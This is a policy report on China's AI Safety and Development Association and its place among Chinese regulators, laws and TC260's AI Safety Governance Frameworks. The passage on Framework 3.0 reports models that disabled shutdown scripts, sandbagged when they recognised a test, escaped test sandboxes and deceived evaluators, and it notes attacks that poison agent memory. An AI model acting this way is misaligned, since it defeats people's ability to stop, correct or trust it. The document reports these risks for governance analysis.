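# CnAISDA's place in Chinese AI governance and state policy

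## What CnAISDA is and which bodies run AI policy in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government-affiliated think tanks, CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development). Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Qi Zhi Institute hosted its public launch in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to DigiChina's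 *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, CnAISDA's website gave its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar research institutions around the world.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets guidance on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also research topics such as "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The US Department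 of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept many of its core functions.

China had a practical reason to want such a body. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina judged that the lack of a Chinese institute at least partly explained the absence, but left open whether the organisers had also wanted to keep China out. The fullest account of what followed is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), based on dozens of interviews and written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper found that CnAISDA, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test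 models itself and showed few signs of taking on any domestic function. Its structure resembled that of the newer institutes in Canada, France and India, which divided the work among existing organisations.

### Anquan and the two names

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for national security (*guojia anquan*) and cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*), and it is also used for AI safety in the sense that the foreign institutes use. Depending on the context, a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may be concerned about hackers, leaked data, politically unwelcome text or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Singer and Sheehan (2025) found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that before late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant control of content.

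CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, while its English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may stress safety for foreign listeners while the Chinese order keeps development first at home. This is an inference from the wording, but it fits official Chinese usage. The 2023 rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, in that order, and President Xi Jinping regularly stresses the balance between the two. The Chinese name follows this standard wording. The English name was not settled at the launch. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced CnAISDA in Paris, called it a "Network" in a newspaper article that same month.

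### Who decides what

Communist Party leaders set the direction of AI policy, usually in short phrases that ministries must then turn into workable policy. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Five months later a standards committee published guidelines on AI emergency response. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi promised better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

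The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the Party leadership. It issues national plans and administrative regulations and sends draft laws to the National People's Congress, the legislature. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over companies. It began as a regulator of internet content, then added recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI later that year. Providers file their services with the CAC, whose specialists check how models answer politically sensitive questions. Singer and Sheehan count 238 generative AI services filed in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The CAC's concerns have recently widened beyond content. The newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026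 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gained influence relative to the CAC when growth slowed after 2022. Chinese officials judge a ministry's influence partly by its place in a regulation's list of signatories. The NDRC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. It also began coordinating checks on whether new regulations would hurt the economy or business confidence.

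The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial policy and much of the work on technical standards. It oversees CAICT and CCID, two of CnAISDA's eight members. On 26 August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin announced that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

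Three other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan and led AI policy until the CAC overtook it. In 2021 the ministry published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs deals with other governments. It issued China's statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, and the head of its arms control department led the Chinese side in a first AI dialogue with Britain on 20 May 2025. After President Trump's visit in May 2026, the ministry announced that China and the United States would set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described the agreement as the end of a two-year freeze.

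The Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-espionage, has also entered the debate. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he did so in a magazine that the CAC publishes, and that he described AI-made rumours as a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". The word for "security" there is again *anquan*, used in a very different sense from the one in CnAISDA's name.

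### Binding rules, standards and pledges

In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts these bodies' policy instruments into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards.

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services of July 2023. The CAC's first draft, in April, would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of the experts' suggestions, but providers still have to carry out security assessments, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. Singer and Sheehan consider the strength of the pushback unusual. The episode is relevant to CnAISDA's influence because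 Chinese academics changed a major AI regulation without an official body of their own, about a year and a half before CnAISDA's launch.

Later binding rules have been similarly specific. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and data embedded in the file. Another regulation covers AI companions (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

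On 28 October 2025 China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, which covers AI. Under the article, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. It is in a chapter on what the government should support and promote. AI Safety in China concluded that the article created no new obligations for developers and did not address any specific AI risk.

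Standards and guidance come mainly from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which has ties to the CAC and also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework. After the Politburo session, TC260 issued emergency guidelines dated 22 September 2025. They sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade each on four levels according to the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. They do not include loss of control. Companies are to prepare response teams, run drills, monitor their systems and report serious incidents to regulators. Such documents carry less legal force than a regulation, but companies can hardly ignore them, since TC260 spelled out in technical detail how to comply with the 2023 measures.

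Voluntary pledges are the lightest policy tool. Around the start of 2025, an industry alliance guided by MIIT published safety commitments from sixteen or seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The two Carnegie papers give different counts.

### The unfinished AI law

China regulates AI through this collection of separate texts because it has no general AI law. Discussion of such a law grew in the early 2020s, but the government postponed the law when catching up with American developers became the priority. Legal scholars have written model laws in the meantime. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of two of them, co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with people from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a single statute.

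Official language on AI legislation became more urgent during 2026. In March the standing committee of the National People's Congress promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). On 11 May the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), and undertook in the preface to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. However, the plan lists no AI law, either among the fourteen drafts for submission to the legislature or among the further drafts in preparation.

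The NDRC has since become the most vocal advocate. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described two lines of work. The first is "basic and comprehensive" legislation to serve as the main framework for AI law. The second is narrower rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the announcement, noted that China still had no unified national AI law. Wang's reported remarks did not include a date, a draft text or the name of a drafting body, so the May plan remains the better guide to how close a law is.

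### CnAISDA's place among these bodies

CnAISDA does not issue rules, approve services or adopt national standards, and it has no assigned part in writing the AI law. The generative AI measures predate CnAISDA, and Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law assigns the tasks it lists to the state in general. The State Council's 2026 plan names a drafter for each of its 38 numbered laws and regulations, and CnAISDA is not one of the drafters. Drafters can come from outside the ministries, since the China Law Society, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, is co-drafting a supply chain regulation. Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues cite any law or regulation that founds CnAISDA or gives it a task.

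CnAISDA helps represent China abroad and, according to Singer and colleagues, advise the government. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a stronger body, leads talks with other governments. At the same press conference on 3 November, the NDRC's Wang called AI safety a problem that no single country could solve and proposed joint work on safety standards, vulnerability reports and risk warnings. AI safety institutes do similar work, but Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) records Wang's appeal to "multilateral frameworks" and no mention of CnAISDA.

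## The official policy documents and how CnAISDA's programme compares with them

Xue Lan, the policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chaired CnAISDA's launch event in Paris. I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that he told the audience CnAISDA brought together China's expertise to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short diplomatic text that the government issued in 2023. TC260, the standards committee, gives the same purpose for its AI Safety Governance Framework.

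### The Global AI Governance Initiative

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), President Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Bletchley summit opened about a week later. China had therefore circulated its own principles before it attended a summit whose agenda Britain had written, and before the first AI safety institutes existed.

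The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a preamble and eleven proposals. Much of it concerns relations between states. Under the Initiative, suppliers of AI products to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". All states, whatever their size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. The Ministry also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but American export controls on advanced chips are the obvious target.

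The proposals on risk are much less specific. China says countries should promote a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, and developers should make sure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace it. The text does not define the levels, assign the testing to anyone or describe a result that should stop a release. China also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international body to govern AI. It wants more representation for developing countries, and assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it.

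The Initiative's preamble calls for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, which the Ministry translated as "security". TC260 and CnAISDA later translated the same word as "safety" in their English titles.

Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed that China's standards writers treat the Initiative as a guiding framework. He was speaking at a TC260 event on 1–4 November 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit, and his remarks were recorded by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. TC260 published its first framework ten months later.

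### The Third Plenum's call for a supervision system

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following years. The plenum's decision included the goal of establishing a system for supervising and regulating AI safety. Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most prominent and authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point.

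The decision did not specify which risks the system should address. The surrounding passage covered public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which would suggest large-scale physical or technical harm, but the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A later *People's Daily* article by a senior Jiangsu provincial official was closer to the foreign institutes' concerns. It called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. Because that article carries much less authority than the decision or its explainer, a broad reading of the risks is better supported.

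The decision also did not promise a new institute, but according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers took it as a hint that China would create one with domestic functions such as testing. CnAISDA appeared seven months later without those functions. If the Plenum's call has produced a supervision system, it would be found in the work of the regulators and TC260.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

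TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of implementing the Initiative. The Framework is guidance and imposes no legal duties. It sets out technical and administrative measures for two groups of risks. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms that nobody can fully explain, poisoned or unlawfully collected training data, and flaws in the underlying software and hardware. Application risks come from how the technology is used, and range from cyberattacks and fraud to effects on public opinion and social ethics. The Framework makes model developers, service providers and users all responsible for safety, under government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.

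This first version already included loss of control. TC260 listed among the ethical risks a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. It also listed the risk that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Each was a single entry in a long list, with no principle or procedure of its own.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the drafters as the government together with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. The new version added a third group, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on employment, ethics and society. It also introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade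 depends on where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it. A shopping chatbot and a similar model that helps run a power grid can therefore fall into different grades.

Version 2.0 put more emphasis on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, because defects in such a model can pass into every product built on it. TC260 also raised loss of control from a catalogue entry to one of the document's governing principles, but the committee's emergency response guidelines of the following week still omitted it.

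### Version 3.0 and self-improving AI

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The preface warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. It describes a "self-accelerating" trend that has already appeared, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the warning to argue for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information.

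The principle on loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The last three items repeat the wording of the Politburo's April 2025 study session almost exactly, and the phrase about human control goes back to the Initiative. TC260's addition is an example of a prominent risk, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) whose behaviour gets out of control. Another principle calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", which it lists alongside national security and the public interest.

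The risk catalogue is more concrete than these principles. Under "behaviour that deviates from expectations", TC260 lists models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. Some models that were ordered to shut down kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. The British and American institutes work on these problems.

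The same catalogue shows that *anquan* also covers supply chains. TC260 lists supply chain risk among the inherent risks and attributes it to "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The catalogue thus puts American chip policy in the same class of risk as models that resist shutdown. The committee takes a middle position on openness. Users can remove the safeguards of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy, but the safeguards of a closed model are opaque and hard for outsiders to check.

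Agents account for most of the new material. The main text describes weak points in an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory. An attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory, for example, can distort its later decisions. An annex sets out a risk management framework for agents and takes up fourteen pages in the English half of the document, twice as many as the annexes on risk grades and trustworthy AI combined.

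None of this is compulsory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the document is a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising AI products. It could also gain some weight in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. A judge deciding what a careful developer would have done could consult TC260's framework, although this is an inference.

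The committee's only commitment on catastrophic risk is that China should "actively study" commonly agreed norms for dealing with it. In the same sentence, the committee names promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

The drafting of version 3.0 is better documented than that of its predecessors. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, and the participants included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, neither of which is a member of CnAISDA. The announcement describes the other participants only as professional institutions, research institutes and companies, which would fit any of CnAISDA's eight members. CnAISDA's name does not appear in the announcement or the preface.

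In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Academy expects supervision to combine companies' self-assessment, third-party verification, and review and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's centre says that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Three CnAISDA members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, already evaluate models and could plausibly take on some of the third-party work without CnAISDA.

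### CnAISDA's six-point proposal

CnAISDA's programme is a document it shared at the Paris event in February 2025, after version 1.0 of the Framework and before version 2.0. Singer and colleagues reproduce it in English and Chinese. The programme's six proposals cover an inclusive system of global governance, misuse of AI, substantial risks, transparent cooperation between institutions, technical safeguards, and help for countries with less capacity. The table compares the programme with the two official texts that existed at the time.

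| Subject | The Initiative (October 2023) | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | CnAISDA's proposal (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI | Supports such an institution within the UN framework | UN as the central platform for consultation, with AI safety institutes active alongside it |
| Red lines and early warning | Testing by risk level; no red lines | Sharing of information on threats, and emergency response; no red lines | Scientific consensus on red lines; early warning of dangerous systems, with "thresholds" in the English version only |
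| Catastrophic risk | Not named; AI must stay under human control | Not named as a category; lists loss of control and help with weapons | Names "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and seeks the means to curb dangerous models |
| Developing countries | More representation, and assistance with AI and its governance | More representation, and cooperation with the Global South | Help from leading countries with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing |

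All three texts mention the UN and developing countries, and they share much of the language around them. All three open by calling AI a new area of human development. CnAISDA also borrows the Initiative's phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". Both CnAISDA's text and the Initiative call for action against terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups, in Chinese wording that is identical for more than twenty characters. CnAISDA evidently drafted its text with the Initiative at hand, as one would expect from a body that claims to implement it.

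Only CnAISDA's proposal includes the red lines, an explicit reference to existential risk, and a role for AI safety institutes, which did not exist when Xi announced the Initiative. The role for these institutes adds to China's usual position by placing a network of technical bodies beside the UN. At the Paris event, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, went further. He argued that the UN's role in such problems remains limited, and that managing extreme risks such as loss of control depends more on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology.

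CnAISDA's boldest phrase is weaker in Chinese than in English. In English, CnAISDA calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. A threshold is fixed in advance, and a developer or government can be held to it. In Chinese, CnAISDA calls only for early warning about such systems. The Chinese text also omits the English reference to manipulation of public opinion and mentions only making and spreading false information. It is unclear which version came first, or whether the differences were deliberate.

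CnAISDA's proposal asks for respect for international law and local legal systems, but leaves out some of the Initiative's central demands. It does not mention sovereignty, exclusive groups, technological monopolies or coercive measures. CnAISDA was seeking partners among Western institutes, so it had good reason to omit these complaints. The Foreign Ministry could continue to make them, and TC260 raised the supply chain again in version 3.0.

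Since CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the official texts have moved closer to its concerns. Loss of control became a principle of the Framework in 2025, and catastrophic risk entered its statement of aims in 2026. The similar wording does not show that CnAISDA influenced the change, which several other sources could explain. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, fifteen months before the launch. TC260 had listed loss of control in 2024. The cases in version 3.0 come from industry reports, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic were also attracting attention in China. Thresholds and red lines, CnAISDA's most distinctive requests, would be stronger evidence of its influence, but TC260's principles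 for version 3.0 contain neither.

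## Is CnAISDA a state body or an academic network?

Observers mostly agree on the facts about CnAISDA but variously describe it as China's official AI safety institute, a coalition that scholars built and the state then backed, or a diplomatic front. They disagree about who started it, who controls it and how much of an organisation exists behind the name.

### Three readings

CnAISDA claims to be China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) wrote after the Paris launch that China's major AI research institutions had established it "under the support of the Chinese government". Fu Ying, the former vice minister who announced it, used almost the same words in a newspaper article that month. DigiChina noted that the summit's official list of side events labelled it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The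 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, accepted the claim in an August 2025 note on its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, calling CnAISDA China's "official AISI counterpart". On this reading, CnAISDA need not be a government department. Even if it is small, it is China's institute as long as Beijing supports it and does not support a rival for the role.

Singer and colleagues give more credit to the scholars. They describe the founders as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea from the edge of government until officials adopt it. In their account, a group of Chinese experts with many foreign contacts had worried about catastrophic risk for years. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in late 2023, these experts wanted one too and worked out a form that suited Chinese politics. They judge that the government gave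 its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global talks.

The two readings overlap. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the IAPS paper and co-wrote the Carnegie paper with a third author, so they evidently see no conflict between an official role and a scholarly origin. The disagreement is about whether officials ordered the creation of CnAISDA or agreed to something that experts had proposed.

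None of the main accounts fully defends the view that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front, but there is a reasonable case for it. CnAISDA made its debut abroad, with an English-only website, three months after other governments had formed a network of institutes without China. Its only clearly defined job was to talk to foreigners. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, by a newsletter writer who attended several of the side events, comes closest to this view. The writer calls CnAISDA "not even a concrete organization" and doubts that a list of famous institutions means much without an agenda, authority or resources. But the writer attributes this to indecision, not deception, because Chinese research institutions had no single leader on AI safety and the government either had not settled its approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

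A later Geopolitechs article, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, predicted that a planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. A body whose value was mostly diplomatic would be easy to replace. Singer and colleagues also call CnAISDA "a passport to important conversations" for the Party leadership, though they consider its experts' concern about AI genuine.

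### Rival bids and the choice of a network

The first sign Singer and colleagues found that China might set up a national institute came in June 2024. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference that month, Chinese and Western speakers took part in a panel on AI safety. Remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, prompted several of the Chinese panellists to speak in favour of a Chinese institute.

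Several groups then tried to become that institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. An institute named similarly to the foreign ones opened in Shanghai in July. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng directs and which operates at the city level, followed in September. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared. DigiChina found one, first archived in September 2024, that used CnAISDA's exact Chinese name but did not identify any person or organisation behind it.

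Zeng used the same name in a speech at the United Nations that month. A slide mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly analogous to an AI safety institute. A scholar had shown the name to a foreign audience five months before the Paris launch, which fits the account that experts built the coalition. This is not conclusive, because officials could already have approved the plan in private. Zeng belongs to a national committee on AI governance and would have been well placed to know of any such approval.

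When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, China still had no institute to send. Elmgren and Guest raised the question that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Besides deliberate exclusion, DigiChina suggested that bureaucratic friction might have slowed China down, or that Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not having it invited. That fear would help explain why rumours of an imminent launch circulated for months without an announcement. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an American attempt to set testing standards among Western countries and shut China out.

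The order of events does not distinguish the scholars' motives from the diplomats'. A month before the panel in Beijing, governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul had agreed to build the network, and China was not among them. After that, anyone in China who wanted an institute could argue both that AI was dangerous and that China was absent from the network.

Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition meant the government did not have to "pick winners" among the competing institutions and could decide later who should do what. In a follow-up article for AI Frontiers, they call this political pragmatism. Their explanation also fits Geopolitechs' account of an undecided government. These are all outsiders' inferences, but CnAISDA's membership supports them. The network left out both of the new city institutes and included longer-established institutions from the same two cities. Zeng's institute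 in Beijing did not become a member, but his employer, the Institute of Automation, did, and he appeared among the experts on CnAISDA's website.

### The department behind it

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could not say which part of the government supported CnAISDA. They suggested that it might be the NDRC, the planning agency, whose role in AI had recently grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) provides some circumstantial evidence for this, reporting that the NDRC's annual work report in March referred for the first time to building safety and ethics into AI research and applications. The newsletter also noted that CnAISDA claimed government backing but that no government representative had yet endorsed it in public.

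On 26 July 2025, about six weeks after the Carnegie paper, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He was speaking at a session that CnAISDA organised at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his statement as the first public confirmation by an official. Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, also addressed the session. CAICT's account, which the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reposted, records both speeches.

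Huo's remark is good evidence that the government backs CnAISDA but weaker evidence that the NDRC is its patron. He runs a centre attached to the commission, not one of its policy departments, and he is not reported to have named any department. He also described the institutions as the founders and the government as their supporter, much as Singer and colleagues do. MIIT presumably agreed to the plan as well, since two of its institutes joined.

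### Who supervises and funds the eight members

Concordia AI divides CnAISDA's members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks. The table adds the body that oversees each member and the member's main types of funding.

| Member | Supervisor or public sponsor | Main sources of funds |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT and CCID | MIIT | State funds, and income from research and services for government and industry |
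| Tsinghua University and Peking University | Ministry of Education | Central budget, research grants, tuition fees and gifts |
| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the State Council | Central budget and research grants |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, which supported its founding | Public support, with company partners |
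| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Mainly public support |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai city government, which supported its founding | Mainly public support |

All eight members have state backing, but in different forms. MIIT can assign work to CAICT, but it has no such authority over Tsinghua, which belongs to a different ministry, or over a laboratory sponsored by the city of Shanghai. No single ministry supervises all the members, so none could run CnAISDA simply by instructing its own subordinates. Only the State Council and the Party leadership rank above all eight, as they do above nearly every other public institution in China.

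State supervision of its members does not make CnAISDA a government office. A ministry's authority over an institute covers its staff, budget and leadership. That authority does not pass to an alliance the institute joins, and it gives the alliance no power over anyone else. DigiChina found at the outset that some members belonged to ministries and that all were under state supervision, but it saw no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office.

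CCID is the least academic member. It has little specific connection to AI, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and provides testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle CnAISDA's administration, as it does for industry groups, or argue for development against members more concerned about safety. Military ties can matter to foreign governments even when an organisation is described as academic. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The US generally justifies a listing by an organisation's links to foreign military activity.

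### Legal form, leadership, staff and money

In China a national association ordinarily registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and in most cases a government or Party department must sponsor it. A registration would therefore show both CnAISDA's legal form and the department responsible for it. I-AIIG's descriptions of CnAISDA from 2025 and 2026 mention neither a registration nor a sponsor. The Chinese name uses "network", a looser term that doesn't require a particular legal form, so the word "Association" in the English name is not evidence of a registration.

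The leadership was equally unclear at the start. In February 2025 CnAISDA's website listed ten experts without their roles, and nobody had announced a director. The contact address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues thought the leading Tsinghua figures might form a secretariat if CnAISDA ever created one. They also found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, had about £50 million a year from the government and more than 100 full-time employees. The AI Frontiers article, published after the Shanghai conference of July 2025, reported that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

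CnAISDA's status in 2026 is less certain. It organised a workshop in Shanghai on 18 July, which is reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The report's closing description of CnAISDA calls it a "collaborative network" that its eight members initiated jointly, and names no director, secretariat, staff or budget. A news item about a workshop might not give such details, so their absence does not prove that the gaps remain, but there is no sign that anyone has filled them.

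Tsinghua appears to do much of the work, since three of the workshop's four co-hosts were Tsinghua units and I-AIIG published the report. The fourth co-host was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a research institute of China's state-run foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to explain China to other countries. Its involvement slightly supports the diplomatic reading. The 2026 description omits the earlier phrase about the government's support but keeps the claim to represent China. The omission may only be an editor's choice.

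A network without its own legal form can still be a government body. France announced its AI safety institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. INESIA brings together existing organisations such as the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, the state computer science institute. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister, steers it with a directorate of the economy ministry, so outsiders can identify who is responsible for it. Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and started with C$50 million over five years.

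CnAISDA has no publicly identified steering office, as the French institute does, and no public budget, as the Canadian institute does. These gaps matter more for its standing than its loose structure or missing registration, because a foreign institute that reaches an agreement with CnAISDA cannot tell from the public record which Chinese department, if any, has committed to honouring it.

### The people who speak for it

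CnAISDA's standing depends heavily on four people, three of them at Tsinghua. They work at universities and research institutes, but each has close ties to the state.

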